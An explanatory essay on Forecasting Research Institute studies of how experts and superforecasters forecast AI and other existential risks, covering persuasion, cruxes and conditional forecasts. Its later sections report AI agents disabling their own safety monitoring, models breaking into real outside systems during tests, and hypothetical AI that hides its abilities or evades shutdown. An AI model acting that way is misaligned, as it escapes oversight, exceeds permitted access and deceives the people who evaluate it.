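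Karger described the tournament's four stages in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that each included both groups. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words to explain them. Because they saw the other group's forecasts and arguments at the same time, it is hard to tell whether someone who changed their forecast had learned something or simply deferred to the other group.

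Every participant forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The organizers had spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

They also set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accuracy on the short-run questions, using a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. This does not work for questions about 2100, since few people will care about a bonus they might collect in 78 years. For those questions, participants gave their own unpaid forecasts and then, for a reward, predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The idea is that the best way to predict a well-informed group's answer is to work out the right answer oneself.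 Karger and his colleagues had tested this on 1,500 members of the public with short-run questions. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no reward. For the tournament, however, the organizers mainly reported the unpaid forecasts.

To reward persuasion, the organizers gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. In their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they asked for explanations that would move other people's views in the right direction.

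### What the two groups forecast

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. This threshold is lower than the one for the existential catastrophe that forecasters considered in the 2023 study. The table gives the final median forecasts. For AI and nuclear weapons, "experts" means specialists in that field.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
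|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear weapons, with biological threats in between. Their median forecasts for extinction differed by 2.6 percentage points on AI and about half a point on nuclear weapons. In relative terms, however, the disagreement was almost the same, since the experts' median was 7.9 times the superforecasters' on AI and 7.4 times on nuclear weapons.

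The two groups' agreement on natural causes shows that experts do not simply give higher numbers for everything. Both groups could start from a record of asteroid impacts going back millions of years. Different priors should matter little with that much shared data, but no such record exists for AI.

The two groups were also fairly close on what AI would be able to do. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one in 2060. They disagreed much more about the consequences. AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters put the chance at 2% to 3%. In the written debates, the less worried participants were more confident that people would solve the technical problems of controlling AI, or would choose not to use systems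 that seemed dangerous.

Anyone who uses these forecasts has to decide which group to believe. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, treated the tournament as the best available source on future biological catastrophes, and his conclusions about the value of faster science depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

### How far they moved

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end of the tournament, these medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap between them fell by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6.

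The two groups converged much less in odds than in percentage points. The experts' odds were about 13 times the superforecasters' at the start and 8 times at the end. Both groups lowered their odds, the experts by about half and the superforecasters by about a quarter. If each group had partly persuaded the other, the superforecasters should have raised theirs. So most of the fall in the percentage gap came from the experts becoming less worried, and the superforecasters may have had little to do with it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the cause could have been persuasion, or news during those months that people were paying more attention to AI safety.

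He also warned against relying much on this convergence. It passed the usual test of statistical significance, but the test assumes forecasts are independent, and these people had spent months talking to each other. About half of the experts dropped out during the tournament, against about a fifth of the superforecasters, and a group's median can change just because some members leave. Karger thought those who left would probably not have changed their minds much anyway. The organizers had too few early forecasts on the short-run questions to measure how much forecasts changed.

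### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (*International Journal of Forecasting*) that neither side "materially moved the other's views". They argued that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians sifting through clues about the distant future, but is less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they reported that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

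The first finding fits their explanation, but it also fits ordinary differences in priors, which matter more for 2100 because there is so little data. The overestimates are better evidence of a mistake, because they can be checked against other people's actual forecasts. Even so, someone who can't see those forecasts may reasonably use her own opinion to guess them, and a worried person who does this will guess too high.

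Participants had more mundane explanations. Many complained that their teammates barely took part in the discussion. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In some exchanges, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, a superforecaster replied that these were just one philosopher's opinion, and they got no further. There were too many questions, and people typed comments on a website when a guided conversation might have worked better. One biology expert recalled failing to convince the superforecasters, partly because the rules restricted sharing dangerous information.

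Critics also questioned the participants' expertise. Only 32 of the 169 were AI specialists, so a typical argument about AI involved people who worked on something else. Some of the worried participants thought the superforecasters were new to the subject, and at least one skeptic thought the worried participants had only a superficial grasp of machine learning. The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks were not real, so selection affected that group too. These problems make it hard to tell what experts in general believe, but they matter less for whether people with opposed views converge, since the tournament did bring such people together.

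The incentives were weakest on the questions that divided people most. Participants could earn money for predicting each other's views on extinction, but not for the accuracy of their own forecasts for 2100. The prizes for explanations also depended on teammates' votes, and people may vote for arguments they already agree with.

A separate experiment raises doubts about the numbers. The organizers asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. They then showed the same people about ten known probabilities of rare events and asked again. The new median was one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Some people had simply chosen the lowest number on the list, so the second answer is not necessarily better. But changing how the question was presented moved the public's answer by far more than the gap between experts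 and superforecasters. By 2024 the organizers had not tried this on either of those groups, who are probably more used to small probabilities. The two groups' agreement on asteroids suggests that they can use such numbers the same way as each other, at least when they have data.

The organizers also found that people who gave high forecasts for one threat tended to give high forecasts for the others. This could reflect a general pessimism or optimism, which by Hanson's argument should make both sides trust their priors less. But people might also have good reasons to think civilization is fragile, or might expect AI to make biological and nuclear disasters more likely. Karger said the data could not distinguish between these explanations.

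He rejected the suggestion that the tournament was too superficial for us to learn anything from it, since critics can always say that people should have spent longer on a question. But nobody could tell from the 2022 results whether more careful discussion would have helped. The institute designed its 2023 follow-up, which dealt only with AI, partly to find out.

### The first results

In September 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI.

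The clearest case was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters' median forecast for when an AI system would win a gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025. OpenAI, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, said its system had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students, with no tools or internet access.

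The institute also scored forecasts on three standard tests of AI systems: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
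|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. This is some evidence that the experts had a better idea of how fast AI was improving. It is weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains most of the results.

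Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but there the experts' forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and in AI that expectation happened to be closer to the truth.

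Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

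The institute then divided participants into four groups by the accuracy of their short-run forecasts and compared the groups' forecasts of risk by 2100. It found no meaningful relationship between accuracy and forecasts of long-run risk, for AI or any other threat. So trusting the better short-run forecasters gives no reason to prefer high estimates of extinction risk to low ones.

### Why the surprise did not settle the argument

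Fast progress in AI does not by itself vindicate the people who were more afraid of it, because a result can favor one view of 2100 over another only if the two views led to different predictions about that result. Karger looked for such differences before the questions resolved. He told Rodriguez and Harris that he compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third, and found that their median short-run forecasts were much the same. He called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to show who was right.

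The experts as a group predicted the AI results better than the superforecasters did, and they were also more worried. But the comparison of thirds suggests that worry was not the reason their predictions were better. Someone could have foreseen the Olympiad medal and still believed that governments and companies would keep such systems under control.

A surprise shared by two forecasters doesn't necessarily bring their forecasts closer together. If an expert at 3% and a superforecaster at 0.38% each gave the early medal a likelihood ratio of two, they would move to about 5.8% and 0.76%, and the gap between them would grow from 2.6 percentage points to about 5. The medal did give the superforecasters a reason to raise their forecast, because it makes an early arrival of human-level AI more likely, and in 2022 they had more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction when asked to assume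 that such AI would arrive by 2070. But the experts also have reason to think an early arrival is more likely.

People can also disagree about how much test scores matter. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a later study of different forecasters, those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later. But Epoch AI points out that someone might expect human-level AI to take decades and still predict rapid gains on tests, if they think the tests have little to do with the abilities that matter.

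Questions that resolve later may show more clearly which group forecasts better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, that will be strong evidence for the experts' view of how fast AI develops, although forecasters who expected it could still disagree about whether such a system would be dangerous.

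## The 2023 collaboration between skeptics and concerned forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute held its follow-up in April and May 2023, with 11 people skeptical of the danger from AI and 11 concerned about it. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposed views agree on what evidence would change their minds and look for it together. After eight weeks, the skeptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median had fallen from 25% to 20%.

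Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The 2024 report covers four possible explanations for the disagreement: the two groups had not engaged with each other's arguments, they disagreed about what would happen by 2030, they disagreed about what would happen in the longer run, or they had different worldviews.

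### How the collaboration worked

The institute picked 11 skeptics from the 2022 tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to give forecasts above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

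The organizers counted a collapse as unrecoverable if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the human population stayed below one million, for at least a million years.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. As extra preparation, the skeptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk, and most attended three question sessions with specialists in the subject. The project was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern persuades skeptics than of whether the case for skepticism persuades concerned forecasters.

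Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of a larger question. Moderators led about 35 of these calls, and most of the remaining discussion took place on an online forum.

The organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes. They also gave a conditional forecast, the probability of an existential catastrophe if the answer was yes.

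### How far they moved

The gap between the two groups' medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and the ratio between their odds fell from about 333 to 208. The groups' forecasts never overlapped. By the end, the highest forecast among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the way society was responding to AI. OpenAI had just released its model GPT-4, and regulators and the public were starting to pay attention. The participant with the largest change, from 60% to 30%, cited this growing public awareness. Another went from 65% to 55% after discussions on the forum, giving more weight to the possibility that AI takes over without wiping people out. The project had no comparison group that followed the same news without taking part, so it is hard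 to say how much the collaboration contributed.

Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typo and one made no change. Their median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it isn't clear which way they moved as a group.

Some skeptics raised their forecasts for reasons that had little to do with evidence about AI. One doubled a forecast in deference to the other participants, most of whom had given higher numbers. Another thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. This skeptic realized the current forecast might therefore be too low and raised it tenfold.

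### Whether they understood each other

Critics of the 2022 tournament had suggested that the two sides never absorbed each other's arguments. At the end of the 2023 project, the organizers asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics had argued that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The concerned participants included all three points when they summarized the skeptics' case.

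The skeptics also did well. They mentioned the speed of AI progress, the commercial pressure to be careless, and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). They also mentioned instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against poor engagement in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because the researchers themselves judged how similar the summaries were, and each side left something out. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics' version omitted the concerned group's first argument, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The main points that the organizers drew from the concerned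 group's answers did not include the skeptics' argument that 2100 is too soon. The groups turned out to differ greatly on both matters. Still, people who could explain this much of the opposing case had clearly listened to it, and they remained about 20 points apart.

### Measuring what a crux is worth

If the groups disagreed mainly about what AI would be like in 2030, learning the answers to questions about 2030 should remove much of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this with two measures.

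The value of information is how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer to a crux. Let U be the catastrophe and C a yes to the crux. Then

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

where

D(new, old) = new × log(new/old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new)/(1 − old))

D comes from a scoring rule that grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. D measures how much a forecaster's expected score would improve by switching from the old probability to the new one, if the new one is right.

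Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown at 35%. Her forecast of catastrophe would rise to 28% if AI showed this and fall to 15.7% if it did not. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (D) of her new forecast from her old one, using base-10 logarithms, is about 0.0080 in the first case and 0.0027 in the second. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.0045, which is the crux's expected value of information. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217. The crux therefore provides about 2% of the maximum, a good result by this project's standards.

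The comparison with the maximum matters because someone at 0.1% is already almost certain, so their maximum is only 0.0034, compared with 0.244 for someone at 25%.

The organizers calculated the probability each participant would give to the catastrophe if the answer to a question turned out to be no. They used the person's other three forecasts, so participants did not have to make this one themselves. The organizers discarded 13 of the 647 sets of answers because the calculation gave impossible or implausible results.

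No question came close to settling the matter for most people. Rosenberg and colleagues found that even the median concerned participant's best crux was worth only 5.3% of the maximum, and the median skeptic's was worth 9.5%. Six questions were worth nothing to the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release.

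### Waiting for one's own side

For each group, the most informative crux resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' crux was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk at 5% or more in 2030. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimate had halved.

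| Question | Skeptics: share of maximum value | Concerned: share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become more worried | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers become less worried | 0% | 2.43% |

Participants probably thought that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, convincing new evidence must have appeared. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this more likely than that participants were planning to copy their friends. Participants did not draw the same conclusion about people whose reasoning they distrusted. One skeptic, Gus (all participants' names are aliases), wrote that the alignment researchers thought so differently that a change in their views might not be a reason to change his or her own. Elga described this situation, in which people who disagree about many related questions have reasons not to treat each other as equals.

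These cruxes are less useful than their ranking suggests. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters from the tournament, so they were partly predicting their own future opinions. Predicting that colleagues will change their minds also doesn't identify what evidence would persuade them.

### A crux that should bring two people closer

The second measure, the value of discrimination, is the amount by which two people's disagreement should shrink once they know the answer to a crux. Rosenberg and colleagues call a crux convergent if the disagreement should shrink and divergent if it should grow. They measure disagreement between probabilities *a* and *b* as D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*), which simplifies to

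disagreement = (*a* − *b*) × (log-odds of *a* − log-odds of *b*)

It therefore depends both on the gap in percentage points and on the gap in log-odds.

The best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues compared all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, and this was the best convergent crux for 49 of them, counting both a ten-minute and a one-hour version.

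Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, were the median pair when ranked by the share of their disagreement that the one-hour version was expected to remove. Blake put the chance of a yes at 15%, and Yael at 31.5%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

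Rosenberg and colleagues weight the two outcomes using the geometric mean of the pair's odds of a yes, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. The expected disagreement is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466. They report the fall from 0.493 as 5.35%, which they convert to 1.22 of the original 22.7 percentage points. Weighting the two gaps in percentage points directly gives an expected gap of 21.7, a fall of about 4.6%. The figures differ because their measure also accounts for log-odds. The participants' conditional forecasts are public in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, so others can try different measures.

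Either answer would move Blake's and Yael's forecasts in the same direction, but Yael's would move much further. A yes would multiply Yael's odds by about 1.5 and Blake's by 1.1, widening the gap. The gap is expected to shrink only because a no is more likely and would lower Yael's odds.

The expected convergence also depends on whose probabilities are used. By Yael's own probabilities, Yael's future forecast must average 22.9%, and since Blake's forecast hardly changes, Yael should expect the gap to stay about the same. Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does, and so expects Yael's forecast to fall to about 21% on average. All of the expected convergence comes from giving some weight to Blake's view.

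If any two people agree on how likely the answer to a question is to be yes, they cannot expect the answer to reduce the gap between them, because each person's present forecast is already the average of the forecasts they expect to hold after learning it. A good convergent crux must therefore be a question to which they assign different probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues give an ideal case in which one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would fall below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove over 99% of their disagreement about catastrophe.

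Participants also disagreed about what an answer would mean. Most thought a yes from the evaluators would be bad news, but it would have lowered the forecast of Ume, a concerned participant, from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a dangerous system clever enough to pass the test would probably hide its abilities, so one that displayed them was probably safe. James, a skeptic, thought the three abilities might exist only in a weak form, and that a yes would prompt people to strengthen their safeguards.

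### A crux that should drive two people apart

The strongest divergent crux was whether alignment researchers would become much less worried. The median pair was Riley, who put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and Claire, who put it at 0.0000001%. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of becoming much less worried, and Claire gave them 1%. Riley would lower the catastrophe forecast to 15% if this happened and raise it to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire's forecast would stay the same in either case.

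Combining their probabilities gives about a 5% chance of a yes. The likely outcome is therefore that Riley becomes more worried, and the expected disagreement rises by 10.33%. As with Blake and Yael, only the concerned participant moves much, and the skeptic thinks a yes is less likely. This time a yes would be reassuring, so the skeptic's doubt makes the gap likely to grow. (The only skeptic who began as low as Claire later reported a typing error and changed the forecast to one in a million, which hardly affects the result.)

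Even within the groups, participants disagreed about what it would mean for the risk of catastrophe if world output exceeded its previous record by more than 15% in some year by 2070. Ten of the 22 thought this would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, would change their forecasts of catastrophe in opposite directions. Vincent would go from 30% to 60%, because such growth would mean that AI had become very powerful. Stella would go from about 10% to 1%, because the question's rules required the growth to come from AI that humans controlled. The gap between them would grow from about 20 points to about 59. Jern and colleagues' condition for opposite movement applies here, since what growth implies about catastrophe depends on what else a person believes about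 AI.

### The cruxes in December 2026

By December 2026, developments in AI had settled one of the questions, and whether they had settled another depended on its exact wording. The table gives each group's median forecasts for four of the questions, with the skeptics first. The medians often come from different people, so the figures in a row may not fit together exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of a yes | Catastrophe forecast if yes | Catastrophe forecast if no |
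|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 20% | 0.10% / 23.75% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% | 0.10% / 22.78% |
| Developers try to disable an AI after it seeks power | 5% / 30% | 0.20% / 30% | 0.12% / 17.78% |
| An intergovernmental AI safety body includes the US and China | 15% / 25% | 0.10% / 17% | 0.12% / 22.22% |

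The mathematics question required an AI system to be "responsible for" solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of it found with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

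Under the question's wording, researchers at Open Philanthropy must judge whether prompts to an AI system identified the key pieces of the solution. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". That seems enough to resolve the question as yes.

The skeptics had considered a proof before 2030 twice as likely as the concerned group did, although the experts' 2022 forecasts of AI progress had been more accurate than the superforecasters'. The median skeptic said a proof would barely matter, and the median concerned participant said they would be slightly less worried after one. Participants spent only ten minutes on these answers, and the proof could come at any time before 2030. Someone who imagined it in 2029 might react more strongly if it came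 in 2026.

The evaluators' question is harder to judge. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest simulated company network without help. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. These results suggest that AI could gain resources by hacking. But for a yes, evaluators must also conclude that a model can plan its own replication and successfully resist deactivation, and neither report concludes this. Two of the concerned participants had expected evading deactivation to be the hardest part. One of them, Zoe, noted that copies running on rented servers would leave traces.

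If evaluators do reach it, the skeptics' reaction is uncertain, because Rosenberg and colleagues give the median skeptic's forecast in that case as 1% in their main results but 0.25% in an appendix.

The shutdown question depends on what counts as disabling a system. A yes requires developers to try to "disable or destroy" an AI that cost at least $10 million, after it does something on a list that includes hacking on its own initiative and getting around its developers' attempts to restrict it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. That behavior arguably belongs on the list. OpenAI also wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research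 model gained limited internet access. The pause could count as an attempt to disable the model, but a strict judge could say that a temporary pause is not enough, and the question doesn't specify who judges. The median concerned participant's forecast would differ by about 12 percentage points between a yes and a no.

Alex Lawsen, who commented on the study, had raised a related problem. If asked to suppose that the answer to a question like this is yes, a skeptic may picture a harmless case that only technically qualifies, while a concerned forecaster pictures an AI defying a government. Their conditional forecasts would then differ even if they would react the same way to the same event.

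The US and China have taken steps toward cooperation but have not created the kind of body the question describes. That body must have a budget of at least $20 million and the job of promoting and verifying adherence to standards for AI development, and leaders of alignment organizations must agree that the people who run it understand existential risk. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but neither is such an organization.

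### Different expectations about the long run

The groups agreed more about the next thousand years than about the rest of this century. At a participant's suggestion, the organizers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI. These were extinction, a fall of more than half in the world's population, and very low human well-being, which meant a rating below 4 out of 10 in the median country. The median skeptic put the chance of at least one of these by 3023 at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. They differed on when it would happen:

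| When a bad outcome from AI occurs | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

These are separate medians, which is why the skeptics' column adds up to more than 100%.

This agreement came from asking a broader question over a longer period, not from anyone changing their mind. The groups still disagreed about extinction this century. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the skeptics' was about 0.02%.

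Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The organizers defined it as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450 and three skeptics said never. Some participants added that such a change would not necessarily be bad.

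The skeptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. They thought some important tasks might still need people long after AI could do most others, as had happened with driving. They also thought robots might improve more slowly than software, and AI might run short of useful training data. The median skeptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

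Explaining the disagreement by long-term expectations partly restates it, since a forecast for 2100 is itself a long-term expectation. But the survey does show where the groups disagree. Both already expect AI to outperform people at mental work, so more evidence that it can will do little to distinguish between their views. Evidence about how quickly such systems take over physical work and important decisions should be more useful.

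### Different worldviews

Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed disagreements that went beyond AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about complicated events usually fail. The concerned participants gave more weight to arguments with several steps, and often started from the fact that humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction.

Teshi, a concerned participant, thought the two sides were multiplying the probabilities of different events. Skeptics multiply the probabilities of the steps that must all occur for humanity to die out, while concerned forecasters multiply the probabilities of the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Four steps to disaster with an 18% chance each give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Four conditions for survival with a 93% chance each give a 75% chance of survival, and so a 25% chance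 of catastrophe. The estimates for each step look modest in both calculations, but the results roughly match the two groups' initial medians.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed whether this was a difference in worldview. One objected that the concerned group might trust long arguments only when they are about AI, which could be special pleading. Another replied that the skeptics could point out that nothing like this had ever happened, while anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it would occur. The first reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when they are necessary, and that the argument about AI should be trusted less because of its failure to persuade people with good forecasting records.

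The institute cannot settle this with its data because it asked participants only about AI. It could have given the same people a disputed question from another field and checked whether the concerned group again trusted theory more. Until someone does that, "worldview" is mostly a label for the disagreement that the other explanations don't account for.

### How much the results can show

The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is not evidence about opinion among experts in general. The funder's staff recommended some of the concerned participants, and another foundation might have found people with different reasons for concern. With 11 people in each group, many of the crux rankings could also be due to chance. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from their participants, only a few questions stayed near the top.

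The conditional forecasts were unstable. One crux was whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned participants' median forecast if this happened was 37%. After they spent about an hour on the same question, it was 17%. People may also misjudge how they will react to events. Concerned participants did not expect new AI policies to change their forecasts much, but several later lowered them because governments had begun to take an interest.

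The organizers asked about only one crux at a time. Several surprises together might change people's minds far more than any single one, but we can't add up their separate effects because the events are related. For example, an AI that can evade shutdown is more likely to exist in a world where AI can also write better AI. So we can't infer how much the disagreement will have shrunk by 2030 from the finding that the best single crux removes about 5% of it.

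Small changes of mind are also common after adversarial collaborations on other subjects. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in the social sciences. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One scholar said that people "don't seem to change their minds much. They just open them a little wider." These figures probably make the method look more effective than it is, since all the respondents came from finished or nearly finished projects.

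By a simple count, the 2023 forecasters did better than that, since 15 of the 22 changed their forecasts for reasons other than a typing error. But most of the changes were small, and few participants credited the other side's arguments. The scholars also had the advantage of being able to design an experiment together and see the result before the project ended. The forecasters could only agree on what to look for, and would have to wait up to seven years to see it.

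## A panel of experts asked again after nine months

The Forecasting Research Institute picked its 2023 participants because they disagreed, and then had them study AI risk together for eight weeks. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a much larger group whose members mostly watch AI develop and answer a survey about once a month. In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel again how much AI will have changed society by 2040, a question from its first survey nine months earlier. The experts' and superforecasters' average answers had moved closer together, and the public's had fallen further behind both.

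### Who is on the panel

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The institute looked for the experts a government would be most likely to consult, and 12 of the experts on the panel had appeared on *TIME*'s lists of the most influential people in AI.

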